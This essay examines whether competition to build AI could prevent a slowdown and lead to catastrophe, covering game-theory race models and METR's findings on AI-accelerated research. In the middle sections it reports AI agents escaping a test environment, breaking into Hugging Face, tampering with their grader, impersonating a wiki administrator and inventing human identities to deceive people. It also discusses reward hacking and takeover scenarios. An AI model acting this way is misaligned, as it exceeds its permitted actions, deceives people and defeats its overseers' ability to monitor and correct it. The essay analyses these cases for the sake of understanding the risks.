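# Could a Collective Failure to Slow Down AI Lead to Catastrophe?

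## The claim, its parts and its terms

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta train and release more capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models every few months. Some researchers, and since 2026 the heads of several of these companies, think this pace is too fast. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, and that competition keeps every company and country from slowing down while someone works out how. They fear a catastrophe, meaning mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

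The claim is partly about machines and partly about people. A reader can accept that AI may become dangerous but expect governments and companies to stop in time, or think the danger is slight but still find the competition reckless.

### Where the worry came from

The fear that machines might take over is older than the fear of a race to build them. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate* (2026) traces it to the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control. Within ten years, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that intelligent machines would pursue their own goals and that people would be unable to stop them.

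In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that far surpasses human ability. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*, recalls that the book alarmed Elon Musk and Bill Gates, and that Musk then began trying to build such a system himself. Researchers soon began to study the competition to build AI. One early example is *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical model published in a journal in 2016 and cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

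A year later, researchers who had met at Asilomar in California drew up 23 principles for the field. The fifth, in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." The principles did not make anyone responsible for checking compliance. In *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, Conn (2017) collected reactions to the fifth principle, including that of the AI professor Susan Craw, who doubted that anyone could police it. Conn also quoted Musk's view that a competitor that races "will crush" a company that holds back.

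Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that careful development takes time and money, and that a company that takes the time may lose the advantage of being first. Companies may therefore each invest too little in safety, even if all of them would prefer safer systems. They added that being first is not always an advantage, a qualification that later versions of the argument often omit. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and where that matters more than the head start, companies are under less pressure to cut corners.

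The debate reached the general public in 2023, with an open letter asking for a six-month pause. In 2026, calls to slow down began to come from inside AI companies. That July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers (companies training models at or near the highest capability so far) signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The short statement contains most of the argument that follows.

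### The argument in five premises

1. Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely.
3. Slowing down would make it less likely.
4. Each company and each country has reasons not to slow down alone.
5. They will not manage to slow down together.

If all five hold, the world may suffer a catastrophe that it could have made less likely, because nobody slowed down.

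People accept the first premise with very different degrees of alarm. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI models on human feedback, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about AI, goes further in *The Problem* (2024), where it calls human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods. Katja Grace reported in TIME in 2023 that, in a survey of more than 550 AI researchers, nearly half put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence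 at 10 percent or more. The survey measures opinion, and these experts had no track record of forecasting such events. But a 10 percent chance is enough to support the premise, which is only about what could happen.

The premise that speed adds to the danger assumes that safety work will not speed up as much as AI development. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives the usual reason for the premise: rapid development leaves less room for caution and less time for society to adapt. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work.) In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) adds recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. He writes that this, left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. If AI accelerated safety research just as strongly, faster progress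 would not obviously add to the danger.

Slowing down AI helps only if people can do something useful with the extra time. Amodei thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. The MIRI essay estimates that the work may need "multiple generations of researchers". Both sides accept that slowing down would help, but on MIRI's estimate an extra year or two would hardly matter.

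The last two premises differ, because a company that refuses to slow down alone may still sign an agreement that binds its rivals too. The fifth premise therefore needs its own support, and *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) offers some. Developers can train models covertly and copy the finished ones, and nobody may be able to tell which capabilities are dangerous until a system has them. Also, if every increase in investment still brings a strategic advantage for as long as competitors are advancing, each party keeps raising its stake toward the most it can afford, and slowing down is not a stable outcome. The paper grants that in formal models the result depends on the numbers used. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, holds in its subtitle that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium.

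Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). This is the chance that the argument is sound, which differs from the chance of a catastrophe because a catastrophe could also happen without a race, for example if a company with no rivals made an honest mistake.

### Two games and an externality

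Economists call it a coordination failure when people end up with an outcome worse for all of them than one they could have reached by acting together. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, has two standard models of it.

Two shop owners on the same street who would both like Sundays off can face a *prisoner's dilemma*. If one closes, the other gains by opening, and if one opens, the other loses customers by staying shut. Whatever the other does, each does better by opening, so both open, and they share over seven days the trade they used to share over six.

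Two friends who have arranged to play tennis on a cold morning are in a *stag hunt*. Each would most like to play, but would hate to be on the court alone. Staying in bed is tolerable whatever the other does. Both will come if each trusts the other to, but if either has doubts, both may stay home. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

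With two AI developers as the players, the games differ only in which outcome ranks highest. In the table, 4 is the best result for "you" and 1 is the worst.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| You race, the other slows down | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| You slow down, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In a stag hunt, a developer that can see its rival slowing down does best to slow down too, so reliable information may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, it would still gain by cheating, so an agreement also needs penalties. *Against racing to AGI* attributes the prisoner's dilemma view to those who favour racing, and disputes it. Grace also rejects the comparison with an arms race, because the winner may be the AI itself. She compares the situation instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may drown everyone,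 including themselves.

An *externality* is a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Failed brakes can injure pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. Since pedestrians are not the manufacturer's customers, it has less reason to spend money on reducing the risk to them unless the law makes it pay. When a company takes a small chance of a worldwide disaster in return for a large profit, nearly everyone bears a risk they did not choose, as the pedestrian does.

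### Three versions of the claim

People who warn of a failure to slow down AI mean different things by it, and what would count as evidence depends on what they mean.

In the sleepwalking version, society does not notice the danger. MIRI writes that the pace of AI has caught governments and voters "flat-footed". In CryptoSlate's *‘People deserve to know this threat is coming’*, Max Winga of the campaign group ControlAI also blames ignorance rather than apathy. Evidence for this version would be that most voters and legislators had never heard the argument, and stronger evidence would be that they changed course once they had. People who understand the danger and carry on regardless are evidence against it. The sleepwalking version is plainly false of developers by now, given who signed the July statement, but it may still be true of much of the public. Awareness would not be enough to prevent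 a disaster, either. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes a scenario in which disaster strikes even though most of society, including governments, knows that something terrible could happen at any moment.

In the racing version, everyone sees the danger and races anyway. Joe Benton, who resigned from an Anthropic safety team in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are "trapped in a race to build superintelligence", as Choe reported in *SOUNDING AN AI ALARM*. In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says company heads think they have to stop but will do so only if everyone else agrees to. Developers cutting safety tests after a rival's release would be evidence for this version, and a company slowing down alone, at a real loss to itself, would be evidence against it. Amodei (2026), in *We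 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead. That is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field.

A less charitable reading is that the companies do not much want to stop and that the warnings are good for business. The blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, noted that a pause would be convenient for a company whose revenue would continue through it. A firm offer could settle which reading is right in a way that public statements cannot, because a company that races only because its rivals do should accept a deal that binds them all and that each can check.

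In the remaining version, the world wants to stop but lacks the means. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately. One of those tools is verification, which lets one party check that another is keeping an agreement. Others are legal. Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support. According to a passage from Anthropic in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*, a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced developers in several countries. If an agreement between willing parties broke down because they could not check on each other, that would be strong evidence for this version. Working tools that nobody used would count against it and suggest that the will was missing.

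Voters could be unaware of the danger at the same time as companies race each other and diplomats lack the instruments to act. These problems need different remedies, because informing people helps those who are unaware but does little to change a company that already knows the danger and fears its rivals more.

### Slowdown, pacing and pause

A *slowdown* is any deliberate reduction in the rate at which AI capabilities improve. *Pacing* is a slowdown in which development continues at a limited rate, so that safety work can keep up. A *pause* is a complete stop to training or developing more capable models, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Usage varies. The introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, for example, applies "pacing" to any intentional slowing.

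Under pacing as Amodei describes it, companies would take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Some of these evaluators would be embedded, meaning they would have continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei is explicit that pacing does not mean halting model training. Progress might even be faster than it is now. Dean Ball, a signatory of the July statement whom thezvi quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. The slowdown is relative to how fast progress would otherwise be. If AI-run research were about to make progress five times as fast, a limit of twice the present rate would cut that speed by 60 percent, but it would still feel like acceleration to anyone outside the industry.

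Pauses differ mainly in how they end. The 2023 letter proposed a pause of at least six months. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute asks for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. MIRI also wants an open-ended halt, applied worldwide, with an "off switch" as a first step. *The Problem* uses this term for a system of tracked hardware, a limited number of monitored sites and an agreed chain of command. People who don't yet want a halt could still support building this system, which would let governments shut down frontier projects if they decided to.

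### The main camps

Supporters of a pause, including MIRI, think that nobody can make superintelligence safe in the time that pacing alone would add. Supporters of pacing, such as Amodei, think that safety is achievable with somewhat more time, and that a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable. Those who think racing is safer expect that if careful developers slow down, a more reckless company or an authoritarian state will build superintelligence first. Those who doubt the danger reject the first premise. One of them, the science writer Philip Ball, treats the extinction story in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* as one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

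Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2026), is an exception. He opposes slowing AI self-improvement, but he worries about a leading company keeping its best model for its own research. He would open the technology to as many people as possible.

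## How fast progress could lead to catastrophe

The second premise, that faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, depends on a chain of causes. AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, so capabilities grow faster than the methods for understanding and controlling them. Companies then deploy systems before finding their flaws, and eventually one of the resulting failures is too large to reverse. The evidence is strongest for the first step in this chain and weakest for the last.

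### AI that speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence that AI is accelerating its own development comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

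METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

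The acceleration matters more if AI is causing it, because each better model can then speed up work on the next. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

Outsiders have to trust METR on this point, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions include METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version.

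METR has an interest in staying on good terms with the companies that give it access, and it acknowledged that it could lose that access by criticising redactions. But it does not seem to have expected what it found. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also explains how outsiders could have missed the acceleration. Progress across the models that Anthropic has released looks steady apart from a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and the acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included.

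Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as before and AI is plausibly the cause. On 6 November, Cotra judged that the company had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

A doubling of overall progress implies that the people doing the research have sped up by far more than a factor of two. Cotra assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If each supplied half of past growth and only the algorithms have sped up, the algorithms must now improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for an algorithmic speed-up of two to three times.

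Better algorithms come in turn from researchers' work and from computing power for their experiments. If both matter equally, output varies with the square root of their product. Researchers would then have to work four to nine times as fast to get two to three times the output from the same computers. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times because the easiest ideas run out first. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is weak evidence but close to her figure.

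It is less clear whether the loop will keep gaining speed. If one generation of models takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes a fifth less time than the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and any number of generations would take less than five years in total. If each generation instead takes a fifth longer because good ideas become harder to find, progress slows even with AI doing the work.

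Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, looks for weak points in the loop in which better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort yields better models. METR's findings persuaded him that the first effect is much stronger than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because researchers need computing power for experiments, and a shortage could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He slightly raised his estimate of the third. He now thinks an intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates until it reaches superintelligence, is more likely but "far from inevitable". Cotra is more alarmed, and writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence less than a year away. METR saw no significant bottleneck in the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted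 its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions entirely on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers told METR of "signs of life".

### When safety work falls behind

Safety work can fall behind even without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the best models are now at level 10 on some capability scale, and safety researchers can reliably check models up to level 8. If both figures rise by two levels a year, researchers catch up with each model a year after it appears. If capabilities instead rise by four levels a year while safety work continues at two, the gap grows by two levels every year.

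| | Best model | Level that researchers can check | Years until they catch up with that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| After one year | 14 | 10 | 2 |
| After two years | 18 | 12 | 3 |
| After three years | 22 | 14 | 4 |

Returning to the old pace after three years would stop the gap from widening but would not close it. Closing it would require capabilities to grow more slowly than safety work for a while, or to stop growing. But if AI also doubled the speed of safety work, the gap would stay at two levels and researchers would catch up in six months instead of a year, so faster progress would make the world a little safer.

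Much therefore depends on whether AI helps safety research as much as it helps other AI research. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that nobody knows how well it carries over to more complex work. Some safety problems have clear answers, but others don't, such as whether a model will still behave well when it has far more power than in any test. Researchers who give such questions to an AI system cannot be sure they can trust its answers. That is a reason to expect AI to help less with safety, though nobody has measured the difference. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

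Training may also hide flaws. In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *'Sock puppets'* in Forbes Australia, he reasoned that training rewards models for high scores and not for helping people. Developers grade a model's answers and adjust the model so that it scores higher. If the grading is imperfect, a model can also score higher by exploiting errors in it, and training then reinforces the exploit along with the useful skills. More capable models can find more exploits. If Christiano is right, a model's test results may improve while its behaviour gets worse, and a company in a hurry is likely to rely on the test results.

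### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 it became known that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had been testing the models in a closed environment. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the models escaped, reached the internet and carried out the attack without instructions from any employee, and that OpenAI's staff did not notice for several days. OpenAI at first regarded the attack mainly as a security problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes it as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found. It traces the attack mainly to a research model used only internally, and says that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks.

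Amodei cites the incident and the acceleration as his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He stresses that a large group of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) worked together, attacked targets unrelated to their task, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Given Christiano's account of training, one would expect agents to tamper with the grader.

In late May, before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI saw models escaping from their test environment and let the evaluation run, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees told top executives months beforehand that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had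 to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. If the report is accurate, the rush to release left a known weakness in place. The incident also shows that a flawed model can do harm before it is released, because testing a capable agent means letting it act.

The breach is much weaker evidence of an approaching takeover. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI's explanation involves bad ways of solving assigned tasks, not a plan to seize power. If acting on earlier signals could have prevented the breach, as OpenAI says, ordinary diligence might have been enough.

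Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, objects to the word "rogue" as a human metaphor that makes good headlines and hides the real issues, but he does not think the problem is trivial. He counts three major incidents in which agents left their test environments and did things that nobody had authorised. In one, during a security evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, agents invented human identities to deceive people. In another, OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for working on their tasks, and made some of their edits under a name that imitated the administrator's. Amodei says that similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which makes it harder to blame a single careless company.

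### From a failure to a catastrophe

A break-in at one company is far from a permanent loss of human control, and nobody has observed the steps in between, so Amodei extrapolates. He imagines agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident but more capable, and worries that within six to twelve months they could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and expects the possible damage to keep growing as models improve without better safeguards.

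A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own machines. But if copies are running on millions of other people's computers, someone has to find and remove them faster than they spread. If no one can, the failure could become permanent without any single dramatic event.

Faster progress also shortens the time between a harmless failure and a dangerous one. Suppose it would take two years to get from a model that can only cause a nuisance to one that can do irreversible damage. If the pace of progress doubles, it takes one year, and governments and companies have half as long to learn from the first failure.

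Releasing a model for anyone to download is a more familiar kind of irreversible step, because the developer has almost no way to take the model back. Users can sometimes remove its safeguards. According to Perrigo, many people put downloadable models three to six months behind the closed ones that carried out the attack. So a company that finds and fixes a flaw in its closed model may gain only a few months before others can download something equally capable.

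Amodei does not show how he arrived at six to twelve months, and his forecast leaves out how much defenders will improve in the meantime. In the second part of his essay, he grants that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Within days of the news about Hugging Face, dozens of companies led by Nvidia formed an alliance to develop open-source tools for cyber defence. Nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from the next generation of models.

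In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A person can fully accept the finding about acceleration and still think that the danger lies with models that do not exist yet.

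### How much time would be enough

Amodei thought the models of 2023 were too weak to justify a pause. They could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. In his September essay he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Researchers could, for example, reproduce behaviour like that of the Hugging Face agents, trace it to some part of the training, change that part, and see whether the next model still does it. He also wants the public to have time to decide how to use the technology.

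Amodei's comparison with experiments on bacteria could also be used to justify waiting indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more realistic to study than this year's. He needs a reason why the right moment is now. The acceleration and the incident give him one, since waiting for better models to study makes sense only while the models cannot do serious harm.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the course of AI, thinks that Amodei's extra year or two would be far too little. Lifland (2026) writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that "many years of slowdown are required" to make the risk very small. The group does not believe that researchers are a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even allowing for companies' plans to have AI speed up safety research. It has also modelled Amodei's proposed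 waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to improve the next. Its median projection is that this would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

Part of the disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. Cutting the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 5 percent would be a large reduction, but most people would still refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. This does not explain all of the disagreement, because Amodei wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

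How long alignment research needs depends on whether what researchers learn from present models will apply to much stronger ones. If superintelligent systems fail in much the same ways as the Hugging Face agents, a year or two of close study could remove most of the danger. If they fail in new ways, the same study might produce models that pass every test until the tests no longer show whether a model is safe. MIRI's estimate of several generations of researchers fits the second case. Nobody has a reliable measure of how far alignment research has come or how far it has to go, so both timetables are matters of judgement. The risk of the shorter one is that a company could reach the end of its extra year, find the models better behaved, and be unable to tell whether it had solved the problem or only trained away the signs of it.

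### Doubts that the danger is real

Ball thinks the debate went wrong before it got to timetables. The alarm of autumn 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic and accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. Ball is dismayed that people so seldom asked where such claims come from. In his view, the technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of exceptional men whose creations nobody else can understand, and talk of AI's supposed danger flatters its makers. He thinks it is a mistake to argue about the probabilities because doing so accepts the industry's framing.

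A claim's origin does not settle whether it is true, and some of the people who are worried fit Ball's account badly. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and has called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". The economist Gans used to side with the optimists, arguing that society should wait for evidence of serious harm before holding AI back. In *It’s worse* (Gans, 2026), he concludes from an outside analysis of the Hugging Face incident that such evidence now exists, much sooner than he had imagined.

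Even so, Ball's suspicion is useful when the public must rely on what companies choose to disclose. METR is independent of Anthropic, but it worked from Anthropic's data, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence others could see. The acceleration may well be real, but a sceptic can reasonably decline to take it on trust.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the later steps in this chain. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish what AI can do in a laboratory from what people actually use it for, and they expect its uses to change slowly. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity because owners had to reorganise production around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, banks and governments to be at least as slow with AI, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. A system would have to work reliably on minor tasks before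 people trusted it with important ones, so they would find most flaws while these were still easy to fix. On this view, doubling the rate of progress at AI companies would not necessarily double the danger to the public.

This is a good argument about hospitals, but it is less reassuring about AI companies, which already use their models to do research and need no persuading to adopt the next one. Caution as a customer could not have protected Hugging Face either, because it had not chosen to rely on the models that broke into it. Christiano's point about training also weakens the case for a trial period. If a model has learned to do well in trials, its good behavior on low-stakes tasks is weak evidence of how it will behave when the stakes are higher.

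Narayanan and Kapoor answer at least part of this concern with resilience, meaning defences that limit the harm whether or not every AI system behaves as intended. An attacker still has to get past passwords, backups, security teams and the inconvenience of acting in the physical world. The small damage at Hugging Face is consistent with their view, but it is also what one would expect to see early on if Amodei is right. If the damage from the next few incidents stays modest while the models become much more capable, the case for resilience gets stronger, and if it grows along with their capabilities, Amodei's extrapolation begins to look sound.

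## How competition lowers safety in a one-round race model

Competition can give careful people a reason to cut precautions, so carelessness is only one possible explanation for OpenAI's reported rush to release its models. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which every team understands the danger and would rather avoid it, but runs the risk anyway. The model is simple enough to work through by hand, and later theorists often return to it.

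### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, representing its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI then either works or causes a disaster for everybody. The chance of disaster is 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety, so a team that wins with a safety of 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing one. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because those teams never finish their AI.

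A safe win is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity*, or how much it minds losing. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and with an enmity of 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model leaves out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Enmity can come from an old quarrel, or from the technology itself if it would give the winner power over the loser. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks to get the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

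All teams choose their safety level once, at the same time. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could gain by changing only its own.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities. To overtake the leader, the second team has to undercut the leader's safety by more than the leader's lead in capability. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win with a safety just under s − lead. That is also its chance of avoiding disaster, so overtaking is worth about s − lead. If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the second team. Overtaking pays when

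s − lead > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > lead / e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at lead / e. A higher level would give the second team a reason to undercut it, and a lower one would add risk without any benefit, since the leader is already winning. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

If the leader is ahead by 0.2, it can choose a safety level of 0.2 and still tie with a rival that takes no precautions. With enmity at 0.5, staying behind is worth half the leader's safety level to the second team. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win with just under 0.4, which it would prefer to the 0.3 it gets from staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.4, the second team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and staying behind is already worth 0.2. So the leader chooses 0.4 and wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

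| Enmity | Leader's safety with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |

At an enmity of 0.5, both teams would gain from a safe race. The leader now expects 0.4 and the second team 0.2, but if both took full precautions, the leader would still win and they would get 1 and 0.5. They would need an agreement to do this, because otherwise the second team would do better by cutting its precautions to just under 0.8 and winning. At an enmity of 1, the second team gets nothing from a race it loses, however safe it is, so it would need some form of compensation to agree to a safe race.

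With the same numbers, the leader could reduce the risk by acting alone. If it could bind itself to complete safety in advance, the second team would win with a safety level just under 0.8, but the chance of disaster would fall from 60 percent to about 20 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that commitment can help. In its model, companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when one convincingly commits to caution, its competitors slow down too.

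Gan (2026) reaches a less hopeful conclusion in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which simulates three companies racing towards AI that surpasses human scientists. In the simulation, if one company adopts the pace that would be best for all three, its rivals slow down only part of the way to that pace, and risk falls much less than under a rule that binds everyone.

In Armstrong's model, the leader always gives up its whole lead for safety, because finishing far ahead is worth no more than finishing just ahead. A real company may prefer to keep some of its lead, since a better product brings in customers before the race ends.

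### Teams, skill and information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens on average, before anyone knows how large the lead will be. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. Dropping all precautions gains a team at most one point, so µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 0.1, the teams are almost equally able and the most reckless one tends to win. If µ is 10, the most skilled team usually wins, whatever risks the others take.

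How much safety teams choose depends on what they know. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The extra danger affects the team's decision only if it wins, which has a 1 in n chance with n teams. The gain and loss balance at s = µ / (en), so teams choose that level, or complete safety if the figure is above 1. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x / (en − e + 1), also capped at 1, so the least capable teams take the fewest precautions.

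With an enmity of 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 | Two teams, µ = 4 | Five teams, µ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Risk falls as skill becomes more important, because teams gain less by cutting corners. Nobody can do much to change how much recklessness helps in developing a given technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where it helps little.

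Adding teams usually raises the risk. When µ is 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 with two teams and 0.33 with five, so the leader can take fewer precautions without losing its lead. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. At an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 percent to about 0.5 percent.

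Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and later models mostly support this advice. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a disaster would hit a company whether or not it took part in the race, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

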